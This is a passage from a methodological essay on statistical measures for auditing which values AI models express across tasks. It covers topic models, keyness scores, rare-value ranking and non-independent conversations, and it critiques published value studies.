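### What a table of labels cannot do

The strongest reason to use the model is that it can reveal a pattern that no one thought to name in advance.

An STM can also include several attributes at once, such as task, language and model version, and estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant. A table of only values and tasks, like the one Huang and colleagues used, cannot show whether a difference between tasks came from the languages users wrote in.

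Near-synonyms are also less of a problem in a topic model. Suppose the labeller calls half of the 200 cases of "healthy boundaries" in the invented corpus "personal boundaries". A table would then have two rows of 100, each with a weaker score, whereas a topic model can put both labels in one theme. A label can also have a high probability in several themes, so "respect" could appear beside "mutual support" in one and "cultural sensitivity" in another.

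However, the model groups similar labels only indirectly. A labeller who writes "healthy boundaries" seldom adds "personal boundaries" to the same conversation, so the model has to connect the two through labels that appear with each, such as "mutual respect". Jiang and colleagues warn that models based on word counts may miss the similarity between "low pay" and "low wage". In their data, STM was also less likely than a method based on meaning to group "vaccine", "vaccination" and "vaccinated".

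### Fitting the text or fitting the labels

Responses give an analyst plenty of text for fitting an STM, but the themes tend to follow the subject of the conversation. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fitted an STM to 1,350 explanations that 15 language models gave for their answers to 90 statistics questions. The attributes were the language model, the exam, the question type and whether the question had an image. Most of the 20 themes were statistical subjects, such as hypothesis testing, histograms and confidence intervals.

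The 15 models had nearly identical mixtures of themes, although their accuracy ranged from 55 to 78 percent. McGee and colleagues concluded that the models organise statistical reasoning in the same way. A simpler interpretation is that every model answered the same questions, so their explanations had to mention the same topics, such as histograms. McGee and colleagues also compared wording and found that explanations by models from the same company were slightly more similar, averaging 0.510 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.481 for models from different companies.

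The same would probably happen with relationship advice. The model would find a theme containing "partner", "feelings" and "trust" and show that it is more common when users ask about relationships, which an auditor would already know. Using the task as the content attribute could help, because the model could then attribute words like "partner" to the task instead of a theme. It is uncertain whether the remaining themes would resemble values.

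Value labels avoid this problem, since the labeller has already set the subject matter aside. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded only about four values per conversation in *Values in the Wild*. Four labels form six pairs, so the study's 308,210 conversations would supply roughly 1.8 million pairs for learning which values go together. With 3,307 values, there are about 5.5 million possible pairs, so the average pair would occur less than once. Anthropic's later list of 339 values has about 57,000 possible pairs, so each would occur about 32 times on average. That is much more data per pair, but the list has already merged the near-synonyms that the topic model was supposed to group.

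Four labels also give little information about any one conversation. Even if the analyst knew which theme each label came from, the standard error of a theme's estimated share would be 25 percentage points when the true share is one half. With 200 words, it would be 3.5 points. An average over thousands of conversations can still be precise, but the estimate for a single conversation depends heavily on what is typical for its task.

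The closest evidence on short documents comes from Jiang and colleagues, who compared STM with BERTopic on 14,238 answers by childcare workers to a question about their biggest challenges. The answers averaged 15.6 words, and about a third had five words or fewer. BERTopic converts each answer into a numerical representation of its meaning and clusters similar answers. STM's themes were often mixtures, such as one that combined "financial", "covid" and "government". STM averaged about −0.08 and BERTopic 0.09 on normalised PMI, which measures how often a theme's top words occur together.

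Value labels lack the typing errors and filler words of survey answers, so STM may do better on them. BERTopic also has a serious drawback. It left 27 to 41 percent of the survey answers out of any theme, and an auditor could hardly ignore that large a share of conversations.

Analysts sometimes combine short documents into longer ones. *The study of short texts in digital politics* (2025) compared models that treated each tweet as a document with models that treated all of a legislator's tweets as one document. Joining all of a user's conversations would mix the tasks that an auditor wants to compare, so the auditor would have to join only conversations with the same task. The study found that adding each legislator's state as an attribute barely changed the themes but increased the fitting time for single tweets from about ten hours to four days.

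### Choices that change the themes

There is no correct number of themes, as Roberts and colleagues state in their guide to the software. A theme such as boundaries might be absorbed into a broad theme of emotional support if the model has few themes, or split into several if it has many. Analysts usually fit models with different numbers of themes, compare statistical measures of fit, and then read the results. McGee and colleagues tried 12 to 22 themes and chose 20. Schulze, Wiegrebe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Topic-Metadata Relationships with the STM*, found 15 and 20 about equally good for tweets by German politicians and chose 15 because the themes were easier to interpret.

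Cleaning the text can also change the themes. When Jiang and colleagues corrected spelling errors and refitted 30 themes, no STM theme kept more than two of its top five words, whereas 27 of the 30 BERTopic themes kept four or five.

Some of that instability may arise because the fitting procedure can settle on different themes depending on where it starts. Roberts and colleagues recommend a "spectral" start, which calculates initial themes from how often words occur together and gives the same result every time. Jiang and colleagues did not explore it. A consistent result can still be wrong, though, and *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) warns that researchers often treat consistency across repeated runs as evidence that they have found the true underlying topics.

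Automated quality scores are unreliable for choosing between models. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 papers that introduced new topic models and found that none had systematically asked people to judge the topics. They then compared LDA with two newer models. At least 15 people judged each topic, either by rating how well its top words fitted together or by spotting a word that didn't belong.

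One of the newer models scored clearly highest on normalised PMI. People's judgements were mixed, with that model doing better when they had to spot the intruder and LDA doing better when they rated the topics. A list of financial abbreviations, including "otc", "qtr" and "nyse", scored a very high 0.56 on normalised PMI, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3. "Medicaid", "medicare", "hospitals" and "welfare" scored 0.13, but people rated them 2.8. In simulated comparisons where people's judgements showed no meaningful difference, even the best automated scores showed a significant one about a fifth of the time.

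The stm software uses a different coherence score, which measures how often documents that contain one of a theme's top words also contain each of the others. Hoyle and colleagues report that this score correlated poorly with human judgement. It would also penalise a theme for grouping near-synonymous value labels, because a labeller rarely uses both in the same conversation. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) proposes having language models judge topics on several criteria, including coherence, repetition and how well they match the documents. This is quicker than recruiting people, but an auditor still needs to read some of the conversations.

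### Naming themes afterwards

The model returns numbered lists of words, and the analyst has to name them. Few may be coherent enough to name. In *Detecting Conversation Topics in Recruitment Calls of African American Participants*, two reviewers read the top words and most typical passages for 45 themes from 106,077 turns of speech in calls about a medical research programme, and found only 12 coherent topics. The two most common themes were automated voicemail messages. Greetings and standard disclaimers could easily dominate themes in chatbot logs in the same way.

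An analyst can also give a theme a name that its top words don't fully support. They might call it "respect for autonomy" because its top words include "choice", "decide" and "options", when it consists mostly of shopping advice. To guard against this, the analyst should read conversations from across the theme, not just the most typical ones, and publish the top words beside the name.

### Shares below zero

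Schulze and colleagues criticised how stm estimates the effects of attributes, because the method of composition uses ordinary linear regression, which can predict shares below 0 or above 1. When they fitted an STM to 10,998 documents, each containing one politician's tweets from one month, stm predicted negative shares for the climate protection theme at some dates.

Rare values make this more likely. Suppose a theme has a share of 1 percent in career advice and 12 percent in relationship advice in English, and 0.5 percent and 3 percent in Japanese, with equal numbers of conversations in each group. A linear regression on task and language without an interaction predicts −1.6 percent for Japanese career advice. Adding the interaction solves this here, because the regression then reproduces the four averages. An interaction doesn't help in the same way with attributes like date, which have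 too many possible values to average separately.

Schulze and colleagues replaced the linear regression with beta regression, which eliminated the negative values by keeping predictions between 0 and 1. The trend over time stayed similar. They also objected that stm mixes two statistical frameworks, because it treats the effects as fixed when fitting the regression, then draws from a distribution of them as if they were random. Their fully Bayesian version avoids this and also shows how much individual documents vary. They found large differences between politicians with the same attributes. An auditor would want to know about such variation because a theme's average share of 10 percent could mean a little in every conversation or a lot in a few.

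### Discovering and testing on the same conversations

Any method that finds categories in data and then tests them on the same data has a more basic problem. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) argues that reusing the data this way creates two risks.

One risk of structural topic models is overfitting. An analyst who tries ten values of K and several ways of cleaning the text will probably find some version in which a theme differs clearly between tasks, even if the difference is due to chance. The analyst can also easily think of a convincing name for an accidental pattern.

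The other risk is that the measurement depends on the sample. If the sampled relationship advice happened to include many conversations about divorce, the model might form a divorce theme, and the share of that theme in every other conversation would depend on that accident. The usual standard errors assume that themes are defined the same way in every sample. STM adds a further dependence because it uses the task to help estimate each conversation's theme shares, which the analyst then compares between tasks.

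Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the documents at random into two halves. The analyst uses the first half to clean the text, choose K, and find and name the themes, trying as many versions as necessary. The analyst then applies the final version once to the second half and estimates the effects there. This is the same as choosing distinctive words in one half and measuring them in the other, except that the analyst also has to fix the theme names and cleaning method before seeing the second half.

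*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, the earlier preprint by Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), shows why the names of themes matter. People read about a man convicted of entering the United States illegally and wrote about what the government should do with him. Some read that he had a previous conviction for a violent crime, and others that he had never been in prison. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people and named the themes using half of the responses, then found that some names were inaccurate for the other half. Renaming the themes then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they surveyed another 1,000 people. This time, two researchers named the themes independently before comparing them. People who read about the violent crime wrote more about deportation and maximum punishment, as they had in the earlier surveys.

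An equal split halves the data for each step. This matters little for a common theme in 300,000 conversations, but a theme found in 40 conversations may be impossible to detect in either half. The split can also be unequal, and the analyst can make sure that both parts contain enough of each task. All of a user's conversations should go into the same part, or the second part will not be a fresh test. Egami and colleagues suggest that a third party could hold the second part. A company could do this for an outside auditor.

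A split does not remove confounders. In the immigration surveys, chance decided which description people read, whereas users choose their own tasks.

### Themes from language models

Recent studies of chatbot conversations have also used language models to find themes. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) had GPT-4o summarise conversations from WildChat, then used the summaries to build broad topics and narrower subtopics. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used TopicGPT to find topics in chat histories donated by users of companion chatbots. TopicGPT prompts a language model to propose topics and assign documents to them. The clustering that produced the tasks in *Values in the Wild* is similar.

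These methods can account for word order and negation, and they return a readable description instead of a list of words. An analyst can also ask for values specifically, which would avoid themes that only reflect the subject matter.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches by having 120 people use topics to answer questions about summaries of US bills or synthetic science fiction stories. The language models' topics were easier to read and generally led to better answers than LDA's, but they were often too general. For the stories, which were built around 16 themes, TopicGPT produced only four topics, while another method, LLooM, produced 269. LDA's groups of stories also matched the true categories better than TopicGPT's on all three measures.

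Having people approve or correct a language model's suggestions achieved some of the best matches, after each person had labelled only about 50 documents. Some of the tests used models as old as LLaMA 2, so current models would probably do better. Human review would still help an auditor catch topics that are too broad to be useful.

*Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) notes that people prefer the topics language models produce, but that the results are less stable and sometimes invented. Once a language model has assigned topics, the analyst again has a table and can use G², weighted log-odds or PMI. The analyst still needs to test the topics on a separate half of the data, because a language model can also find accidental patterns.

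Jiang and colleagues suggest using a method based on meaning to discover themes and an STM to estimate how those themes vary with attributes. In a study of values, a language model could merge near-synonyms into a few hundred categories, and an STM could then estimate how groups of those categories vary with task, language and model version.

### Reporting a fitted model

An auditor with the invented model could report that the boundaries and respect theme's share of all value labels was about 14 percentage points higher in relationship advice than in career advice, with equal numbers of English and Japanese conversations. The report should include a confidence interval from the second half of the data, the theme's top labels, and the results for a few other choices of K. If the difference disappears with slightly more or fewer themes, it is not reliable.

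A theme's share describes the mixture of labels, not how many conversations contain a value. A share of 23 percent could come from one label in almost every conversation or from several labels in a quarter of them. To say how often users encounter healthy boundaries, the auditor needs a count of the conversations where that value appears.

Because the shares add up to 100 percent, one theme's share can grow only if others shrink. In English, the share for planning and efficiency falls from 46.8 percent in career advice to 38.4 percent in relationship advice, although the task has no effect on the theme's score. An auditor who reported only that fall might wrongly suggest that the model expresses less concern for planning in relationship advice. Those responses could contain just as much about planning, plus more about boundaries.

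A structural topic model also needs the attributes and words of each document, so an outsider who receives only totals for pairs of categories can't fit one. It is a poor tool for finding rare values, because analysts usually remove very rare words before fitting. One example in the guide to stm sets the threshold at 15 documents, which would remove filial piety, a value with only four conversations.

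## Should rare or common values rank highest?

The three approaches other than structural topic models can score very rare values, but they differ in how high they rank them. The table gives their scores for the invented corpus, along with a simpler measure, which is a value's rate in relationship advice minus its rate in all other tasks. The weighted log-odds scores use the prior of 10,000 imaginary conversations per group.

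| Value (invented counts) | Difference in percentage points | G² | Adjusted residual | Weighted log-odds | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.1 | 27.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| Healthy boundaries | 9.7 | 923 | 60.8 | 22.5 | 4.32 |
| Filial piety | 0.15 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 3.1 | 5.23 |

Healthy boundaries ranks first by every measure except PMI, which ranks filial piety first. Helpfulness ranks above filial piety by percentage points and G², but below it by the other three measures.

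### How much frequency counts

All five scores rise when a value exceeds its expected count by a larger factor. They differ in how much being common also raises a value's score.

Suppose a value appears in 5 percent of the invented corpus, so its expected count in relationship advice is 100, and the model expresses it there 150 times. A second value is a hundred times as rare, with an expected count of 1. To match the first value's score, the second would have to exceed its expected count by a much larger factor on every measure except PMI:

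| Measure | Multiple of its expected count that the rare value needs |
|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 51 (impossible) |
| G² | 8.7 |
| Weighted log-odds | 6.2 |
| Adjusted residual | 6.1 |
| PMI | 1.5 |

The difference in percentage points depends on the number of extra conversations, which is 50 for the common value. The rare value can't match this, because it appears only 50 times in the whole corpus and would have only 49 extra conversations even if every appearance were in relationship advice. PMI doesn't depend on how common a value is, so a ratio of 1.5 is enough for the rare value to match the common one. The other three measures require ratios in between. G² requires the highest ratio of the three, which is why it ranks filial piety below helpfulness.

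The adjusted residual should be close to the log-odds z-score without a prior, because both measure a difference in units of its standard error. For helpfulness, both are 5.4. For filial piety, the residual is 10.4 and the log-odds z-score is 4.3, much closer to the 4.0 that matches the exact probability. The residual's standard error is 0.28 conversations, so a single appearance is more than three standard errors above expectation. The normal curve does not describe a count that changes in such large steps.

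The problem is worse for even rarer values. If a value appears in two conversations and one is about relationships, its residual is 4.8, above the cut-off of 4.33 that Huang and colleagues used, and its log-odds z-score is 2.8. Both approximations overstate the evidence, because the exact probability that at least one of the two conversations would be about relationships by chance is about 4 in 100, which corresponds to a z-score of only 1.8.

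The two scores also differ for healthy boundaries, at 60.8 and 38.0, because the residual's standard error assumes that value and task are unrelated, while the log-odds standard error uses the observed counts. This gap matters less, since both scores are high enough to leave no doubt that the value and the task are related.

### Comparisons on the same texts

Corpus linguists have compared many of these measures on words. According to Evert, significance statistics such as G² tend to give high scores to frequent words, often including function words such as "the", while effect sizes such as Log Ratio tend to give high scores to very rare words. Evert showed this by calculating each measure's score for every combination of frequencies in two corpora of 100 million words and plotting the scores on a colour-coded map.

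Evert's compromise is the conservative estimate described earlier, based on confidence intervals. Its top 250 keywords overlapped well with those of established measures, which supports calling it a compromise. But the comparison had no independent list of correct keywords, so it could not show which measure made fewer mistakes.

*Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023), the test of keyness measures mentioned earlier, did use such a list, made up of academic vocabulary. The study drew academic articles and fiction from a large corpus of American English and divided them into 100 subsets, each with about 260 texts of each kind. In every subset, Sönning ranked 700 verbs by each measure and counted how many of the 223 verbs on the academic list were in the top 223 places. A random order would put about 32 percent of them there.

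Du, Dudar and Schöch (2022), in *Evaluation of Measures of Distinctiveness*, tested nine measures by how well a classifier could sort texts using each measure's top words. In one test, they used 160 French novels from the 1980s, 40 each of highbrow, sentimental, crime and science fiction. They used each measure to pick the ten most distinctive words for each group and the ten most distinctive of the other three groups combined. The classifier then had to identify the group of a 5,000-word segment using only how often those words occurred. Du and colleagues scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed segments and wrong guesses.

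| Measure | Share of academic verbs found (Sönning) | Median classification score (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| G² | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Wilcoxon rank sum test | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Difference in the share of texts or segments containing the word | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The Wilcoxon test ranks all the texts by how often a word appears in them and checks whether those in one group tend to rank higher. Literary scholars call the measure in the last row Zeta. Both measures also gave more stable rankings than G² across Sönning's 100 subsets, with reliability scores of 0.93 and 0.92, compared with 0.81 for G². Yet about 80 percent of the 47 keyword studies that Sönning surveyed relied on G².

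The ratio of rates did worst in the French test, with a median of 0.22. It also did worst when Du and colleagues used the classifier to sort novels in seven languages by period, either 1840–1860 or 1900–1920. The choice of measure mattered much less when the classifier used hundreds or thousands of words, but an auditor would seldom read a list that long.

These results apply differently to values because the labels usually record only whether a value is present in a conversation. The Wilcoxon test then compares only two ranks and gives practically the same score as the adjusted residual. The measure in the last row becomes the difference in percentage points. G² calculated from conversation counts matches a version that Sönning tested separately, which uses the number of texts that contain a word. That version did considerably worse than the simple difference in the share of texts.

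Both tests favoured common items from the start, which weakens their support for ranking values by percentage points. Sönning left out verbs that occurred fewer than 10 times per million words in the academic texts, so the study provides little evidence about rare ones. The compilers of the academic list also considered how frequent and widespread each verb was, and Sönning acknowledges that this may have given an unfair advantage to measures that reward the same things. In the classification test, a rare word could hardly help the classifier, because most segments would not contain it. Du and colleagues add that helping a classifier does not prove that readers would find a word distinctive.

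Asking people directly doesn't provide a clear standard either. In *Problematising characteristicness*, experts judged key items from biomedical texts. They rated fewer than half as highly characteristic of the field and struggled to agree on what "characteristic" meant.

The criteria in these studies therefore suit an auditor who wants to know what the model's relationship advice is usually like, but not one looking for a harmful value that appears in only a handful of conversations.

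### Why identical groups can look different

Rare items can also have high ratios by chance, which is a problem whichever words or values should rank highest. In *Exploring Measures of Distinctiveness*, Dudar and Schöch created 320 artificial novels by drawing words at random from the same collection of French fiction. They then split the novels into two groups at random, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. Yet the word with the highest ratio was typically 10 to 18 times as frequent in one group as in the other.

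Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, showed that such accidents can also distort a measure of how much two groups differ overall. They studied 508,352 different two-word phrases from speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. They measured partisanship as the average probability that an observer would assign to a speaker's true party after hearing one phrase. That probability would be one half if the parties spoke identically.

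The obvious way to estimate this, from each party's observed phrase frequencies, gives a result that is too high on average. Many phrases occur only a few times, and some of these will come mostly from Republicans or mostly from Democrats by chance. The estimate counts every such phrase as evidence of the speaker's party. Chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out, because a phrase that leans either way makes the parties look easier to tell apart. This error, called finite-sample bias, is largest when there are many possible phrases and little speech.

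Gentzkow and colleagues corrected for it in two ways. They judged how partisan a speaker's phrases were using only other people's speech, so that a phrase peculiar to one speaker could not count as evidence about that speaker's party. They also shrank small party differences to zero, much as the prior does in weighted log-odds. To check for remaining bias, they repeated the analysis with speakers assigned to parties at random, where any partisanship above one half had to be an error.

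The correction reversed the main conclusion. In the uncorrected estimates, partisanship looked no higher in recent years than in the past. After the correction, the chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech rose from 54 percent in 1873–1875 to 57 percent in 1989–1990, then to 73 percent in 2007–2009.

Value labels have the same structure, since three quarters of those in *Values in the Wild* had rates below 0.04 percent. Suppose the model behaved identically in two base-level tasks of the study's average size, 46 conversations each. A value with a 0.04 percent rate would have about a 2 percent chance of appearing in each task. If such a value appeared at all, there would be about a 99 percent chance that it appeared in only one of the two. An analyst who compared the tasks would find almost no rare values in common and might conclude that the model behaved very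 differently in them.

### Are the most common values the most stable?

The same bias affects Huang and colleagues' claim that Claude's most common values also varied least with context. Across tasks, the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) was 1.23 for transparency, 1.30 for helpfulness and 1.42 for thoroughness.

If a value has the same true rate p in every task, and each task has n conversations, chance alone gives its observed rate a coefficient of about

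√((1 − p) ÷ (n × p))

The result depends heavily on how common the value is and how finely the analyst divides the tasks. For the three levels of tasks in the study, it would be:

| Number of tasks | Average conversations per task | Value with a rate of 0.04 percent | Transparency (17.4 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,745 | 46 | 7.4 | 0.32 |
| 458 | 673 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 10,274 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

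Common values would therefore look the most stable even if no value depended on the task at all.

It is unclear how much this affects the published figures, because the paper doesn't specify which level of tasks the researchers used, or whether they used rates or raw counts. Raw counts seem more likely, because the coefficient for helpfulness across the values that users stated was 5.43. A rate that averages about 23 percent cannot have a coefficient above 1.8, but a raw count can, because some categories contain far more conversations than others. If the researchers used raw counts, much of the 1.23 for transparency could come from differences in task size. Chance would contribute about as much as it does in the table, so rare values would still look less stable than they are.

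Even the common values varied considerably between some tasks. The study compared two very broad groups of tasks, and transparency had a share of 5.7 percent in software development and 1.9 percent in creative writing, while helpfulness had shares of 9.0 and 3.9 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps of this size in such large groups. Transparency may still vary less than most values, but the researchers' word "invariant" is too strong.

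A fairer comparison would shuffle the task labels among the conversations, recalculate each value's coefficient, and measure how far the real coefficient exceeds the shuffled one. This would remove the automatic advantage of common values, but it could not recover information that the data lack. If a value averaged 0.04 percent and its true rate varied across base-level tasks with a coefficient of 2, the observed coefficient would rise only from 7.4 to 7.6.

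### Which ranking for which purpose

An auditor screening for rare harmful values should accept many false alarms. In a task with 673 conversations, a value with an overall rate of 0.01 percent, typical of the undesirable values that Huang and colleagues found, would have an expected count of 0.07. If it appeared three times, about 46 times as often as expected, PMI would rank it near the top. Evert's conservative estimate, corrected for 3,307 values, would score it zero unless it appeared a fourth time. But reading three conversations takes little time and might reveal a way around the model's safeguards.

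Reporting PMI alongside the raw counts therefore suits this purpose. An auditor who already knows which values would be worrying doesn't need a ranking and can list every task where each one appears.

To describe typical behaviour, it is better to rank values by the difference in percentage points, after a significance test has removed differences that could easily be due to chance. In the invented corpus, healthy boundaries then ranks first, because its share of conversations about relationships is almost 10 percentage points higher than its share of other conversations. Filial piety ranks last, which is appropriate in a description of what users usually meet. The drawback is that a common value with a modest difference, such as helpfulness, can outrank a much more specific one.

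Comparing models requires a measure that doesn't grow with the number of conversations. In the samples that Huang and colleagues compared, a value with a true rate of 0.04 percent would appear about 121 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only four times for Claude 3 Opus. Chance would typically shift its rate in the Opus sample by about half, so many differences in a ranking by plain ratios would be due to chance. Evert's estimate is a reasonable choice because it gives less weight to small samples. Rates with confidence intervals are easier to read if the auditor cares about only a few values.

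An auditor who wants a single figure for how much two models differ also has to account for the bias that Gentzkow and colleagues found. The auditor can randomly reassign the conversations to the two models, keeping the sample sizes the same, to see how large the figure would be if the models behaved identically.

### Testing the rankings with planted differences

The most direct way to compare rankings is to create differences of known size and see which measures detect them. Dudar and Schöch did this by adding an invented word to their artificial novels. The word appeared 10 times in one group and between 10 and 2,000 times in the other. They ran each setting 100 times and recorded the word's rank. G² and chi-square ranked it first once it appeared 40 times in the second group. The ratio of rates didn't consistently rank it first until it appeared 200 times, because chance had already given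 some real words ratios above 10.

An analyst could adapt this test to values by shuffling the task labels in a real set of labelled conversations, which would break any link between values and tasks while keeping each value as common as before. They would then choose values ranging from very common to very rare and raise their rates in one task by known amounts. Finally, they would rank all the values by each measure, count how many of these chosen values reached the top 20, and repeat the procedure many times.

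The analyst would still have to decide which planted differences should rank highest. A rise from 20 to 25 percent affects five in every 100 conversations. A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent affects fewer than one in 1,000, but it is a tenfold increase. A simulation can't determine which matters more, because that depends on the value and the purpose of the audit.

The test can measure how often each ranking produces false positives and how rare a value can be before no ranking detects it. Suppose 1,000 values each appear in 0.01 percent of conversations, and the analyst raises the rate of one of them to 0.05 percent in a task with 2,000 conversations. That value would appear there about once on average, but about 180 of the others would also appear at least once by chance. Without more conversations, no statistic based on these counts could reliably identify the raised value.

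## What counts as an independent observation?

G², adjusted residuals and weighted log-odds all treat each conversation as an independent observation, but real conversations are often related. A set of related conversations contains less information than the same number of independent ones, so the usual formulas tend to give scores that are too high.

The most obvious link between conversations is a shared user. Someone going through a divorce may ask for advice every evening for two weeks. If the model raises healthy boundaries on the first evening, it will probably do so on many of the others. The auditor then has 14 conversations but has learned about only one person's situation.

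Near-identical prompts have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues illustrate their labeller with a WildChat conversation in which a user wanted shorter product titles for artificial food sold as decoration. The labeller recorded helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A seller who opened a new conversation for each of 300 products would add about 300 to the count of each value. Different users can also send almost the same prompt, for example when a teacher gives a whole class one assignment.

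Values within a conversation are related too, because the labeller records about four from the same replies. This does little harm when an analyst tests one value at a time, since each conversation adds at most one to that value's count. But if the analyst combines values into groups, a single reply labelled "healthy boundaries", "mutual respect" and "empathy" would add three to the count for relationship values. To avoid this, the analyst can count each conversation once if any value from the group appears in it.

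### Effective sample size

If every user has m conversations, the variance of a value's count grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The within-user correlation, ρ, is 0 if a user's conversations are no more alike than conversations from different users, and 1 if they always match. Suppose ρ is 0.2 for helpfulness, which appears in 23 percent of all conversations. If one of a user's conversations expresses it, each of that user's other conversations has a 38 percent chance of expressing it too.

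With ten conversations per user, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, about 1.67, so the residual for helpfulness in relationship advice falls from 5.4 to 3.2, below the cut-off of 4.33 that Huang and colleagues used. The residual for healthy boundaries falls from 60.8 to 36.3, still far above the cut-off. The effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by the design effect, so the invented corpus of 100,000 conversations is equivalent to about 35,700 independent ones.

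A low average number of conversations per user can hide the problem. Suppose 1,000 users each had one conversation about relationships and 20 users each had 50. The average would be just under two per user, but half of the conversations would come from those 20 users. When some users have more conversations than others, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared number of conversations per user divided by the total number of conversations, which is 25.5 here. The design effect is then 5.9, and the residual for helpfulness drops to 2.2. WildChat has an average of about five conversations per IP address, but an analyst would need the whole distribution to calculate its design effect.

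These figures assume that all of a user's conversations belong to the same task. If users spread their conversations over many tasks, their habits affect the value's rate in both the task and the reference set, so much of the effect cancels out. Sampling also helps, because an analyst who draws one conversation in 50 from a large service will seldom draw the same user twice.

### What linguists found when they shuffled texts

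Corpus linguists faced this problem with words, which cluster in texts much as values may cluster in users. Kilgarriff (2005) argued in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* that people never choose words at random, so the assumption that two things are unrelated is never exactly true. Even purchases of cat food and shoe polish might both vary slightly with the weather or the shopper's income. A thousand shopping trips would not reveal such a weak link, but a billion probably would.

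Kilgarriff then randomly split 820 texts from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, into two halves. If words were independent draws, each cell's contribution to chi-square would average 0.5, but it averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the argument about shopping. The two halves differed only by chance, so even a huge sample would contain no real difference to detect. The chi-square scores were high because the test underestimated how much word frequencies vary from text to text. A test that allows for this variation can still be useful.

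Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, looked for such a test. They took the first 2,000 words of each text in a collection of British fiction and randomly assigned 200 texts to each of two groups. They repeated the random assignment 500 times and applied six tests to each of 3,302 words.

Each test produced a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Any differences here were due to chance, so a sound test should have given a p-value below 0.1 in about 10 percent of the splits, below 0.01 in about 1 percent, and so on. The researchers checked whether each word's 500 p-values followed this pattern.

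| Test | What it treats as independent | Words whose p-values broke the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| G² | Words | 65% |
| Chi-square | Words | 57.6% |
| Inter-arrival time (based on gaps between a word's occurrences) | Gaps | 16.3% |
| t-test (compares average rates per text) | Texts | 4.8% |
| Wilcoxon rank sum | Texts | 3.6% |
| Bootstrap | Texts | 3.6% |

The last column shows for how many words the p-values were unreliable. It does not show the false-positive rate, which is how often a test wrongly reported a difference. For the tests that count texts, the p-values were unreliable only for infrequent words found in few texts.

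When Lijffijt and colleagues shuffled individual words instead of whole texts, G² gave p-values that were too small for only 3.9 percent of words, and chi-square gave none that were too small. So both tests work when words are independent, and the clustering of words within texts explains most of the tests' failures.

The name "Matilda" occurred 408 times in fiction by men and 169 times in fiction by women, and G² and chi-square both gave a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 occurrences were in one book, and the other 169 were in four others. The bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.78. Common words can also give misleading results. Chi-square marked "I" as typical of male authors, with a p-value that rounded to zero, while the bootstrap gave 0.52.

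Bestgen's *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora* provides the closest parallel to the residuals in *Values in the Wild*. Oakes and Farrow had compared English from five countries using standardised residuals, with a very strict threshold of about 6 to allow for 509,920 tests. They also dropped words concentrated in a few parts of a corpus, such as "thalidomide", which occurred 55 times in the British corpus but in only one text.

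Bestgen shuffled the texts among the five countries 10,000 times. With a correct test, about ten of these shuffles should have produced at least one significant word. Every shuffle produced at least one, and the average was 170, or 577 without the filter for concentrated words. Oakes and Farrow would have needed a cut-off of 22.80 to reach the intended error rate, and that cut-off would have reduced their list from 1,070 words to 31.

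Repetition should be less of a problem for value labels than for words, because a word can occur 55 times in one text but a value counts only once per conversation. How much users' habits inflate the residuals is still unknown, but an analyst could find out by repeating Bestgen's experiment on logs with user identifiers.

### Counting users instead of conversations

The simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen conversation per user, so that no two conversations share a user. This discards most of the data. With ten conversations per user, the residual for helpfulness would fall to about 1.7, compared with 3.2 if the analyst kept every conversation and corrected the standard error. The rates would also describe the average user instead of the average conversation.

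Another option is to count the users for whom a value appears at least once. Egbert and Biber (2018), in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, did this with words by counting the texts that contained each one. They judged this method, which they call text dispersion keyness, better than four others at finding words typical of online travel blogs. Evert cites their study and another that also found that keywords based on document counts are more robust than those based on word counts.

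Wulff and Gries (2024), in *CLLT 'versus' Corpora and IJCL*, object that this method ignores how long each text is and how often the word occurs in it. They add that, in six corpora, a word's overall frequency accounted for 91 to 96 percent of the variation in the number of texts containing it.

The objection about length is serious for conversation logs. If a value has a 5 percent chance of appearing in each conversation, it will appear at least once for 5 percent of users with one conversation and 40 percent of users with ten. A task that attracts heavy users would therefore seem to have many distinctive values. Both the t-test and the Wilcoxon test can avoid this problem by comparing users' individual rates.

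The right unit of observation also depends on the question. Egbert, Burch and Biber found in *Lexical dispersion and corpus design* that the measured spread of a word depends strongly on how the analyst divides the corpus. They recommend dividing it into parts that are meaningful for the research goal. An auditor who wants to know how many people encounter a value could sensibly count each user as one observation, while one who wants to know whether a single template produced the value would do better to count each group of near-identical prompts as one.

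### Reporting frequency, association and dispersion separately

Since 2021, Gries has argued that no single score can describe keyness. Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, reports three properties of each word: how often it occurs in the target texts, how strongly it is associated with them, and how evenly it is spread within them compared with the reference texts. The last two use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a set of observed shares departs from the expected ones:

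divergence = sum of [observed share × log₂(observed share ÷ expected share)]

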